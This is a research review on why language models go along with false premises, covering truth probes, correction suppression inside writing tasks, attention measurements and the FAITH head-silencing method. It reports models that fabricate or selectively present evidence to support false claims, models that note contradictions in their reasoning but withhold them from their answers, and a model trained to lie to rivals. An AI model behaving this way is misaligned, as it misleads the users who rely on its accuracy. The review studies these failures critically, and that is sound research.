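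In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, inverting the word order as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained a new probe on each altered version. A drop in performance after this retraining suggests that the activations themselves separate true from false less well, whereas a drop with the old probe would show only that it had learned too narrow a pattern.

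On plain statements about topics such as cities and animals, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started at an AUROC of 0.96 or more. Their scores fell steadily as changes to the statements made them less probable to the model. Scores fell most steeply for Llama 3.1 70B (a slope of −1.53) and barely fell for Gemma 3 4B (−0.07). Translation lowered scores more than its effect on probability would predict, and negation did not lower them once the probe had been trained on negated statements. Keeping only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly raised the scores but did not make the decline less steep.

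Haller and colleagues tested Yoda-style wording, which few people use, and left out natural paraphrases because they could not generate them reliably. But typos and odd phrasing are common in real questions, and may help explain why Wagner's probes did worse on Reddit posts than on tidier datasets.

Changing the subject of the questions can affect a probe as much as changing their wording. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trains a correctness probe on each of several datasets and tests it on the others. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but transfer usually failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5. The paper calls these pairs nearly orthogonal, which is too loose a use of the term, since Du and Hu took a cosine of 0.40 as evidence that two directions were related.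 The transfer results are better evidence than the angles. They suggest that a probe trained on trivia may work on false premises about trivia, but needs separate testing on false premises about medicine or physics.

### True within the conversation

Truth probes assume that a statement is either true or false, but a statement can also be true according to the text around it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, distinguish three things a probe might measure when a claim follows a premise:

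- A prior belief ignores the premise and depends only on what the model has stored.
- A conditional belief treats the premise as true.
- A marginal belief takes the premise into account but weighs it by the model's own estimate of whether it is true.

For the Einstein question, a prior belief would date the prize to 1921 whatever the user wrote. If the model's internal state is instead a belief conditional on the user's premise, it would date the prize to 1920, and the model would not contradict that state by going along with the premise.

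Schouten and colleagues tested whether probes respond to context by putting premises before answers to school science questions. For example, the premise that December is during the winter for New York came before an answer about which month has the shortest days there. Each premise appeared once labelled "correct" and once labelled "incorrect". In Llama 2 7B, one logistic probe gave supported answers an average probability of 0.50 with no premise, 0.75 after a premise labelled correct, and 0.61 after a premise labelled incorrect. The probe was trained only on text without premises, yet its output changed when premises were added, so a direction learned from isolated statements does not measure only the model's prior belief.

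An unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, also shifted the same probe's output, by 0.85 to 0.89 times as much as the relevant premise did. Training the probe on text that included premises cut this ratio to between 0.43 and 0.56. Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes do not justify saying that a model believes something, though they allow that the incoherence could come from the probes instead of the models.

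Schouten and colleagues also found that pushing a premise's activations along these directions towards "false" in Llama 2 13B lowered the probe's reading of a claim that followed from the premise by up to about 10 percentage points. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, another open model, the instruction-tuned version responded more strongly than the base version to whether the text called a premise correct. They take this as a sign that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. If that holds for larger models, post-training may encourage accommodation.

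The choice of training examples can make these interpretations impossible to tell apart. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it lied to every rival, then used only conversations with allies to train a probe to read the true bit.

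On conversations with rivals, this probe's AUROC at the last layer was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training labels fit both. With rivals they are opposites, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1:

AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(answer the model should give) = 1

The failed truth probe therefore detected the answer the model was supposed to give almost perfectly (0.994). A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, decoded the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. The second probe had about twice as much training data, and the prompt states the bit, so the probe may have decoded a copy of the prompt. The experiment still shows that a truth probe can fail even when the truth can be decoded from the same activations.

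Probes for false premises have the same ambiguity. A probe trained on isolated statements could track either what is true or what the surrounding text supports, because the two do not conflict in those statements. They do conflict when a user takes a false claim for granted.

Adding conflicting examples helps but may not be enough. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions to find a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. The direction reversed when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few wrong answers. They then trained a sturdier direction on both ordinary and opposite-day examples and tested it during scripted conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the power of chakras and ended up calling itself a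 god.

Right answers to general science questions kept scoring as more factual than wrong ones along the sturdier direction throughout the conversation. On questions about the conversation's topic, the wrong answers came to score as more factual. The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores rose and fell with the role being played.

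A plainly fictional story about a civilization inside the sun changed the readings very little. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the shifts as role-play, in which the model temporarily adopts a position, rather than as a change in what it knows. They tested only a few conversations. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. A single false-premise question also puts much less pressure on a model than a long conversation does.

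Role-play can mislead a probe within a single exchange. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters answer factual questions as themselves and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They tested eight published probes on the resulting 8,916 answers. Many failed, particularly when the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed which were true.

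Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. One makes the false answer more probable, and another gives a character a false private belief. In the third, only the wrong answer follows the instructions. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. The conflict between truth and instructions is a particular concern for false premises, because correcting a question's premise means not answering the question as asked.

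Better training data again produced a better probe. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including examples where the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better than any of the earlier probes. Their questions ask about the disputed claim directly, as in "Was the 1969 Moon landing staged on a film set?", so the result does not show how the probe would respond to a question that assumes the landing was staged.

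## The same false claim presented in two ways

Differences in subject and wording can mislead a probe, so some researchers keep the false claim fixed and change only the request around it. They can then see whether a model that corrects the claim in one setting repeats it in another.

### Alone and inside a routine task

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Knowing but Not Correcting* about Tesla's Model S, which launched in 2012. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the car's key features at its launch in 2008, the model corrected the date. They then put the same sentence inside a longer request from a user who was writing a literature review, wanted formal prose in LaTeX (a typesetting format) and told the model to write only what the request outlined. This time the model presented the 2008 launch as fact. Chen and colleagues call this correction suppression.

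Their benchmark has 300 false premises, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and the researchers checked by hand. Some contradict known facts, such as a request to summarise the Nobel speech Einstein gave for his theory of relativity. He won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. Others concern invented things, such as a 2024 merger between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each model first received the premise alone, as a one-sentence request. It then received up to ten longer versions, which combined three elements at random: background on the user, a format or length for the text, and a scope instruction that discouraged extra commentary, such as "no disclaimers needed". An AI judge, given a description of the error, classified the replies. On a sample of 200, it agreed with human annotators 93.5% of the time about whether the model had corrected the claim.

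| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected inside a task | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

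The suppression rate is the share of premises a model accepted inside a task, out of those it corrected when they were presented alone. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the 300 premises alone and accepted 259 of those inside a task, a rate of 89.6%. The other 30 are the 10.0% in the table, which is a share of all 300 premises.

These figures overstate how often a single user would see the failure. A premise counted as suppressed if the model fully accepted it in any of the ten or so versions, while the premise alone was tested only once. The 10.0% is the share of premises that GPT-5.1 corrected when they were presented alone and never fully accepted in the other versions, not the share of prompts it answered well. A model with an independent 20% chance of accepting each version would accept at least one of ten for 89% of premises (1 − 0.8^10), which is almost exactly GPT-5.1's rate.

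In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave six of the models one combined prompt per premise. GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the claims, up from 0.7% when it was given the claims alone. DeepSeek accepted 60.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%. The effect is still large in several models, but GPT-5.1 is now the fourth worst of the six instead of the worst.

The researchers also added the parts of the task one at a time. Information about the user and the purpose of the text raised full acceptance by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, a mild scope instruction by 10.1, and all the parts together by 32.6. Lack of space does not explain the effect of the length limit, because Gemini 3 Flash accepted more of the claims with a limit of 3,000 words (39.5%) than with a limit of 50 (29.3%). It accepted 14.7% with no limit.

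How often GPT-5.1 accepted the claims depended heavily on the wording of the scope instruction. With a 50-word limit and no such instruction, it accepted 10.3% of them. This rose to 18.3% with a mild instruction such as "without any extra explanations", to 61.0% with one like "no need to verify the basics", and to 90.0% when the user asked for the claim as fact without caveats. Some of this is ordinary obedience, since a user who writes "no need to verify the basics" has told the model not to check, but anyone who later reads the text still gets the wrong date. When the prompt also told GPT-5.1 to ignore its safety guidelines, acceptance fell to 38.0%. Chen and colleagues think such prompts trigger the refusals that models learn in safety training.

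Acceptance also varied with the kind of error. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68.4% of the premises about nonexistent product versions and 54.2% of those with wrong dates, but only 28.2% of those that credited someone with the wrong achievement. The question about Einstein's 1920 prize has a wrong date, though the benchmark had only 48 such claims that Qwen could correct when they were presented alone.

### The same test with true claims

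Chen and colleagues included no true-premise control, so their results do not show whether a task makes a model worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more willing to agree. Sathyanathan and colleagues can partly separate these two effects because they put about 13,000 claims, some true and some false, into requests of five strengths. For example, the weakest request asks the model to verify the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, and the strongest demands a comprehensive report confirming it.

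| How the request presents the claim | GPT-OSS 20B: false claims rejected | GPT-OSS 20B: true claims accepted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: false claims rejected | Gemini 2.5 Pro: true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 78.8% | 63.8% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Tentative belief | 68.7% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Settled fact, asks for evidence | 63.4% | 77.9% | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| Request for a supporting article | 50.2% | 78.0% | 70.3% | 88.9% |
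| Demand for a supporting report | 29.6% | 81.2% | 58.8% | 91.4% |

Both models wrote out reasoning before they answered. As the requests grew more insistent, the models agreed more often with true and false claims alike. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 17 points higher on true claims and 49 points lower on false ones. Some of the suppression that Chen and colleagues measured is probably this general tendency to agree, which does no harm when the user is right. But the losses on false claims were much larger than the gains on true ones, so the models also became worse at telling them apart. GPT-5 Mini was less affected and rejected 63.3% of false claims when the requests were most insistent, down from 79.2%.

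Small changes in how a user expresses a claim can also matter. Earlier work found that models struggle to acknowledge a user's belief when it rests on wrong information, the opposite failure from accommodation. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (2026) extends the test to nine models and 18 ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think" or "I suppose", and reports that the weakness is much smaller or absent with some phrasings. A result from one phrasing may therefore not hold for another.

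### Measurements inside Qwen3.5-9B

To find out what changes inside a model, Chen and colleagues took the 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted inside a task. For each premise, they ran the model on a matched pair of prompts, one that led to a correction and one that led to compliance, and made four comparisons.

They first compared the activations at the tokens of the premise, which appears word for word in both prompts. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 at every layer, so the model encoded the premise almost identically in both settings.

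They then measured how surprising the model found the premise, meaning how little probability it had given to the tokens that actually came next. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four options each time. Across the 134 pairs, the perplexity of the premise alone and inside the task had a correlation of 0.96. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its predictions, had a correlation of 0.90.

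The third comparison measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the premise. In layers 3 to 11, this attention was only about 0.6 times as strong in the task prompts as in the plain ones. In layers 19 to 27, it was 2 to 2.3 times as strong.

Finally, they plotted the last token's activations along the two directions in which the activations vary most, which captured 54% of the variation. The points for corrected and accepted premises overlapped at layers 3 to 7, were furthest apart at layers 11 to 23, and moved slightly closer again at layers 27 to 31.

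Chen and colleagues call their explanation of these results "knowing but not correcting". They propose that the model registers the error in both settings, but the task draws early attention away from the premise while the middle layers determine the reply. Attention returns to the premise in the later layers, after the model has committed to complying.

### Did the model register the error?

The model certainly had the facts, since it corrected all 134 premises when given them alone. The evidence that it also detected the error while complying is the near-identical activations and the matched surprise, but both have simpler explanations.

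One explanation is the order of the text. In the task prompts that Chen and colleagues print, the background on the user comes before the premise, and the instructions about format and scope come after it. Attention only runs backwards, so the later instructions could not have changed the activations or the surprise at the premise, even though the scope instructions and length limits did most to suppress corrections. Only the background could have affected either measurement, and it barely changed the models' behaviour when the researchers added it by itself. The two measurements would therefore probably have matched closely whether or not the model had noticed an error.

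Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a model recognises a falsehood, because a true but unusual statement can have high perplexity and a plausible false one may not. In the Tesla prompt, only "2008" is wrong, but the perplexity is an average over the whole sentence, including the request to describe the car's key features. The high correlation means that sentences that were hard to predict alone were also hard to predict inside a task, which would be equally true of sentences with no errors. It doesn't show that perplexity stayed the same, since the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if the task had halved the perplexity of every premise. To show that perplexity had anything to do with the error, the researchers would need to compare each premise with a corrected version, such as one that dates the launch to 2012.

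The cosine similarity has the same gap. Activations from the same model often share large components unrelated to the property being studied, as Du and Hu found when they removed 100 such directions before comparing what remained. If a sentence with the right year and one with the wrong year also have a similarity above 0.99, we can't use the measure to tell whether the model registered an error.

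A similarity of 0.99 also leaves room for the model's reading of the claim to reverse. Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and a component of +5 along a direction that represents truth. If the component becomes −5 and nothing else changes, the cosine between the old and new activations is

(9,975 − 25) / 10,000 = 0.995

so a claim that the model represented as true would now read as false, with hardly any change in the similarity. The conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied show that context can cause reversals of this kind. In their Gemma models, the reversals appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as a probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted into the later layers. They took their readings at the answer and not at a premise in the question, so this is a reason to check Chen and colleagues' inference, not evidence against it.

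The rise in late-layer attention may come from the way Chen and colleagues adjusted for the length of the prompts. They took the average attention per token of the premise and divided it by the amount each token would get if the model spread its attention evenly. This works out as

score = S × n / m

where S is the share of attention that goes to the premise, n is the number of tokens in the prompt and m is the number in the premise. The premise is equally long in both prompts, but the task prompt has a larger n. Suppose a premise of 20 tokens sits in a plain prompt of 32 tokens and a task prompt of 72, and receives half of the attention in both. The score rises from 0.8 to 1.8, a factor of 2.25, although the share of attention has not changed. These lengths are invented, but they show that a rise of 2 to 2.3 times needs no return of attention to the premise. The drop in the early layers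 can't have the same cause, because the longer prompt pushes the score up. It may only mean that the last token had more other text to read.

The separation in the middle layers is difficult to interpret because every accepted premise came with a task and every corrected premise came without one. The two clusters could therefore reflect formatting instructions rather than a decision to comply. Chen and colleagues could have made a better comparison with another 157 premises, which Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone and never fully accepted inside a task. If the task prompts that led to corrections had separated from those that led to compliance, the difference in text would have been a much less likely explanation.

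Chen and colleagues built a steering method from these middle-layer differences, and it restored some corrections. This suggests that activations there can affect the reply, but it does not show that the model had already recognised the error. A more direct test would put a true and a false version of each claim into the same task and train a probe to tell them apart at the last token. If the probe succeeded on prompts where the model went on to comply, "knowing but not correcting" would have much better support.

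### Premises that a model can calculate with

A model may also accept a premise because it makes the question answerable. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this by adding information to maths word problems from GSM8K. One problem, about a man named Jones, asks for a total in dollars but gives no prices. When told that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. When told that Jones sells each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

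The problem supports neither premise, but only the second gives a number the model can use. Madiraju ran 150 problems in each condition on four open models. Some premises were about a person in the problem, and others were about someone who was not. The table gives the results for people in the problem.

| Model | Flagged as unanswerable, unusable premise | Flagged, usable premise | Gave an answer, unusable premise | Gave an answer, usable premise |
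|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Some replies did both, for example flagging the missing information and then answering anyway. Across all conditions, the models flagged usable premises 8 to 30 points less often than unusable ones. The gap was smaller in the larger models but did not disappear. Madiraju scored the replies by matching phrases, then checked 40 by hand and found that the first version of the scoring had missed many of the answers to usable premises. Correcting this made the effect larger.

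Madiraju also kept the missing fact the same and changed only whether the user asked about it or asserted it. Gemma-4-E2B flagged 86.7% of the maths problems when the user asked for the missing fact and 48.7% when the user supplied an invented one. On reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD 2.0, the figure fell from 94.7% to 52.7%. The two Qwen models flagged at least 94% of the SQuAD questions either way, so only Gemma showed the effect outside maths.

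These results do not show that the models failed to check something they should have checked. Madiraju points out that the models were not told to reject premises that appeared only in the question, so "$42" is a legitimate answer to what the total would be if the price were $3. The premises were also invented but not false, since nothing in the problem contradicts a price of $3. Adopting a price that the asker states is ordinary accommodation. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, likewise draw on human language use to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

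Conditional reasoning cannot account for everything the models did. On SQuAD they sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented premise, which a model reasoning from the user's assumption would have no reason to do. In another experiment, Madiraju replaced one intermediate number in a worked solution with a wrong one and had Gemma-4-E2B continue from there. The model could have checked the number against the problem. When Madiraju deleted a number late in the solution, the model still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time. When he replaced the number with a wrong one, this fell to 34.5%, and the model flagged the altered numbers only 34% of the time.

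Asking the model to check each question first did not help in the one case Madiraju tried. When told to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before replying, Gemma-4-E2B correctly rejected 5% of the questions that contained contradictions, down from 30%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. A hint in the prompt had worked much better for Slobodkin and colleagues, whose models only had to notice that a passage lacked an answer.

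Chen and colleagues' task prompts may work partly through the same mechanism, because a request for 50 words on the Model S in 2008 supplies everything a model needs to write them. No one has tested whether a usable premise changes a model's activations the way a task prompt does.

### What a model writes in its reasoning

A model's written reasoning may also show that it noticed an error its answer does not mention. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with 654 pairs of images and instructions in which the instruction did not fit the image. One instruction asked for the brand of a lipstick on a web page that advertised it as "MAC" but listed another brand in its specifications. Other instructions referred to an object that was not in the picture, could have meant any of several objects, or asked for something impossible.

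Yan and colleagues told six models to write their reasoning and final answer in separate, labelled parts, and an AI judge scored each part on whether it identified the problem.

| Model | All problems: reasoning | All problems: answer | Contradictions only: reasoning | Contradictions only: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 17.7% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| o3 | 28.0% | 13.5% | 40.8% | 5.9% |
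| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 5.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.7% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 identified the problem in their reasoning much more often than in their answers, while the open models scored about the same in both. The open models apparently noticed nothing wrong in most cases. A sentence in the reasoning that points out two conflicting brands is better evidence of noticing than a similarity between activations, because nobody has to infer what it means. But the closed models were the ones that withheld what they had noticed, and outsiders cannot examine their activations. The open models were also small and from 2025 or earlier.

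The format of the test probably widened the gap. A separate space for the answer to "find the brand" encourages a model to give only a brand name. When Yan and colleagues did not ask for separate parts, GPT-4o identified the problem in 35.4% of its replies and o3 in 31.5%, about twice as often as in the labelled answers. For o3, nearly all of the gap between reasoning and answers came from contradictions, and the two scored almost the same on missing objects and impossible requests.

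Yan and colleagues also asked the models directly about each problem, for instance whether the object was present in the scene. o3 answered 83.5% correctly and GPT-4o 65.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models have the skills but do not use them unprompted. In the missing-object category, however, the object was absent from every image, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. GPT-4o also recognised only 28.7% of the contradictions when asked directly, fewer than it had mentioned in its own reasoning. Requiring the models to ask a clarifying question first raised the scores of both OpenAI models above 94%, but the test had no matching images without problems, so it doesn't show whether the models would also question sound requests.

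Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning behind 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 82% of those, it then made small mistakes as it gathered supporting evidence and built on them until it reached a confident wrong conclusion. This differs from recognising that the claim is false and not mentioning this in the answer.

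Other replies look more like withholding. In 43% of the 240 replies, the models presented evidence selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12% they invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. Sathyanathan and colleagues read only failures, so it is unclear whether the models expressed doubt less often when they went on to reject a false claim.

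## Attention heads blamed for false-premise answers, and the effect of switching them off

Rewording a request can show that a model corrects a false claim in one setting and repeats it in another, but not which part of the model is responsible. Yuan and colleagues looked for that part in two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and attributed the false answers to a small set of attention heads, which they call false-premise heads. Their method, FAITH, switches off those heads at the false words in the question. Switching off 5 of the smaller model's 1,024 heads raised its accuracy on false-premise questions about films from 46.5% to 77.7%.

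FAITH appeared as a preprint in February 2024 and in the EMNLP proceedings that November. The experiments, numbers and stated limitations are the same in both versions. The conference version adds a link to the code and four pairs of sample replies, each comparing the ordinary model with the model after the heads are switched off.

### Questions built from facts the model knows

Yuan and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, which stores them as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Albert Einstein, was awarded, the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921). They asked the model a direct question about the subject and relation, and kept the triple only if the right object appeared in the answer. They then replaced the object with a wrong one and inserted the altered triple into four question templates. The film templates include "Why was the film X released in 1975?" and "Who are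 the main characters in the 1975 film X?". The prize templates all ask why a person won a prize.

The study began with 950 prize facts and 5,509 film facts. After the filter, 237 prize facts remained for the 7B model and 457 for the 13B model, and each model's film set contains 1,001 facts. With four templates per fact, the 7B model has 948 prize questions, the 13B model has 1,828, and each has 4,004 film questions. Because the filter depends on which facts a model can recall, the two models answered different sets of prize questions, so comparisons between them are only approximate.

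The 13B model scored 100% on the direct film questions and 24.3% on the false-premise ones, but the 24.3% is an average of four very different results on the same 1,001 films. When the question asked why the film came out in a stated, incorrect year, the model gave the right year for 52.05% of the films (about 521). When the question asked for the main characters, it gave the right year for 0.80% (8 films).

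### An uncertainty score that depends on the right answer

Yuan and colleagues first tested whether a model is less certain when it goes along with a false premise. They computed three uncertainty scores for the film questions and measured how well each predicted a wrong answer.

The simplest score is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. Its AUROC was 0.55 in the 7B model and 0.63 in the 13B. Averaging that score over several sampled answers gave 0.61 and 0.64. A third score, which the researchers call semantic, reached 0.86 and 0.91. It sorts the sampled answers into correct and incorrect ones, merges the correct ones into a single group and leaves each incorrect one as a group of its own. With an apparent sign error in the printed formula put right, it is

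U = −[sum of ℓ over incorrect answers + log(sum of e^ℓ over correct answers)] / (K + 1)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens and K is the number of incorrect answers.

If the model gives five answers with equal confidence (ℓ = −0.5 for each), U is −0.19 when one answer is wrong and 0.50 when four are wrong. The increase comes entirely from the additional wrong answers.

Yuan and colleagues suggest using this score to predict false-premise errors without an external knowledge base. But the score requires sorting answers into correct and incorrect ones, which takes the right answer that a knowledge base would supply. The two scores that don't use the right answer did only slightly to moderately better than guessing, so the evidence that these models are less certain when they accept a false premise is weak.

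### Tracing the influence of the false year

To look inside the model, Yuan and colleagues turned each question into a fill-in-the-blank task by adding a sentence of the form "According to my knowledge, the object linking from subject s via relation r is" after it. They then looked at the model's prediction for the next token. They assume that a model that fails this task will usually also answer the question wrongly.

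They then estimated how much each part of the question influenced the prediction at each layer. Their score for a pair of tokens in a layer is

S = |sum over heads of A × ∂L/∂A|

where A is the attention weight between the two tokens, and ∂L/∂A is the rate at which the prediction error L changes as that weight changes. The product is large when the model attends strongly to a token and small changes in that attention would alter the prediction. They averaged S separately over the tokens of the subject, the tokens of the false object and all the other tokens.

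On the prize questions, the false object had the most influence in the early layers, and its influence there was greater when the model went on to answer wrongly. In the middle layers the influence shifted to the subject, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as the model checking its knowledge of the person. In the late layers it returned to the false object. They conclude that the false object disturbs the model's knowledge of the subject in the early layers.

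The middle-layer shift towards the subject was larger for the questions the model got wrong. This counts against the checking interpretation, because a model that checks a premise more thoroughly should get more questions right. Yuan and colleagues describe the shift as resistance to the disturbance, in which case a larger disturbance might produce a larger shift. The scores are consistent with both accounts because they measure where influence comes from, not what the model does with it.

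### Scoring one head at a time

Yuan and colleagues then measured each head's effect by activation patching. They swapped in one head's output from the masked run, where "XX" replaces the false year, and kept every other head's output from the clean run on the original question. The head's influence is the right answer's score after the swap minus its score in the clean run. Suppose the right year scores 0.20 in the clean run of the Einstein question and 0.55 after the swap. The influence is 0.35, so the head was lowering the right answer's score. A negative influence means the head was raising it.

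The selection algorithm repeats this for every head and every question. Each time a head's influence reaches a fixed threshold, the algorithm adds that head to a list. It then sorts the heads by how often they appear and keeps the most frequent. Here is an invented example with four questions and a threshold of 0.10:

| Head | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Times at or above 0.10 | Average |
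|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.24 |

If the algorithm keeps two heads, it picks A and B, although C has the highest average. This rule protects against picking a head that matters for only one unusual question, but it ignores how large an effect is once it passes the threshold. Yuan and colleagues do not give their threshold.

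In the 7B model, the influential heads were mostly in the first half of the layers, and a few had much more influence than the rest.

### Silencing the heads

FAITH sets the output of each chosen head to zero only at the tokens of the false object. Suppose a head writes (0.4, 0.1) at the word "the", (0.9, −0.6) at the wrong year and (0.2, 0.3) at the word "film". FAITH changes the output at the wrong year to (0, 0) and leaves the other two unchanged. The other heads in the layer still write at the wrong year, and later heads can still read that token.

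Yuan and colleagues silenced 5 heads in the 7B model. In the 13B model, which has 1,600 heads, they silenced 15 for the film questions and 20 for the prize questions. They don't explain how they chose these numbers. They compared FAITH with the unmodified model, inference-time intervention (ITI), DoLa and RepE. DoLa contrasts different layers of the model as it picks each token, to bring out factual knowledge. RepE computes a difference vector from a pair of contrasting prompts and uses it to steer the activations.

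| Accuracy, average of four templates | Unmodified | ITI | DoLa | RepE | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prizes | 14.35% | 23.21% | 20.68% | 20.89% | 38.61% |
| 7B, films | 46.53% | 39.84% | 51.52% | 44.73% | 77.74% |
| 13B, prizes | 4.76% | 5.80% | 11.54% | 23.63% | 24.34% |
| 13B, films | 24.30% | 37.47% | 30.20% | 33.64% | 58.99% |

FAITH had the best average in all four cases and the best score on 14 of the 16 combinations of model and template. Its gains over the unmodified model range from 19.6 to 34.7 points, and the "nearly 20%" in the abstract matches the smallest gain. With the false-premise heads switched off, the models still failed to give the right object for most prize questions, and the 13B model failed on about three-quarters.

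On the 7B model's prize questions, FAITH beat the second-best method, ITI, by 15.40 points. Yuan and colleagues report this lead as 17.72 points, but that is the lead over RepE, which scored lower than ITI. They contrast the 17.72 with a lead of 0.71 points in the 13B model, and argue that FAITH works better in smaller models because larger ones resist changes to their results. The corrected lead on prizes is still much larger in the 7B model. On films the lead was also larger in the 7B model (26.2 points against 21.5), but the gain over the unmodified model was larger in the 13B model (34.7 points against 31.2). The evidence about size is weak because there were only two models, which answered different prize questions and had different numbers of heads silenced.

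### What counts as a right answer

Yuan and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained the true object. This rule is easy to automate but can misjudge replies in both directions. A reply that lists a film's main characters without mentioning a year counts as a failure, even though it doesn't repeat the false year, which may partly explain why the 13B model scored 0.80% on the "main characters" template. A reply that accepts the false year but mentions the true one in passing counts as a success. The sample replies also break off mid-sentence, apparently at a length limit, so the rule would miss a correction that came late.

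The rule also misses other false claims in a reply. In one sample, the model was asked for the main characters in "the 1975 film Family Plot". With the heads silenced, it corrected the year to 1976 but listed the same cast as before, including Katharine Ross and Julie Harris, neither of whom was in the film. The reply counts as free of hallucination because it contains "1976".

Another question assumes that Max Planck was awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1919. With the heads silenced, the model replied that it was 1918, "not in 1919". Planck received the 1918 prize in 1919, because the Nobel committee had held it over, so the question was defensible and the correction was partly wrong. Automatically swapping a year for its neighbour can create premises that are not clearly false.

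Yuan and colleagues take the samples as evidence that silencing the heads does not affect answer quality, but four replies, all successful, can't establish that.

### Heads found on one wording and tested on another

In the main results, Yuan and colleagues tested each set of heads on the template they had used to find it, and they do not describe a separate set of test questions. The results could therefore overstate the effect if the algorithm picked heads that happened to suit those questions. Two transfer tests partly address this. In one, they found heads using a single film template and tested them on all four film templates, though the films stayed the same. In the other, they found heads using a prize template and tested them on the film questions, which changed the subject as well as the wording. They did not try the reverse, from films to prizes.

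The table averages the 13B model's scores over the two film templates where the year comes after the title ("Why was the film X released in 1975?") and the two where it comes before the title ("What was the 1975 film X about?").

| Questions used to find the heads | 7B, all film questions | 13B, year after title | 13B, year before title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same template as the test | 77.7% | 81.3% | 36.7% |
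| Film: "Why was the film X released in 1975?" | 76.9% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Film: "What was the film X released in 1975 describing about?" | 78.3% | 79.2% | 10.9% |
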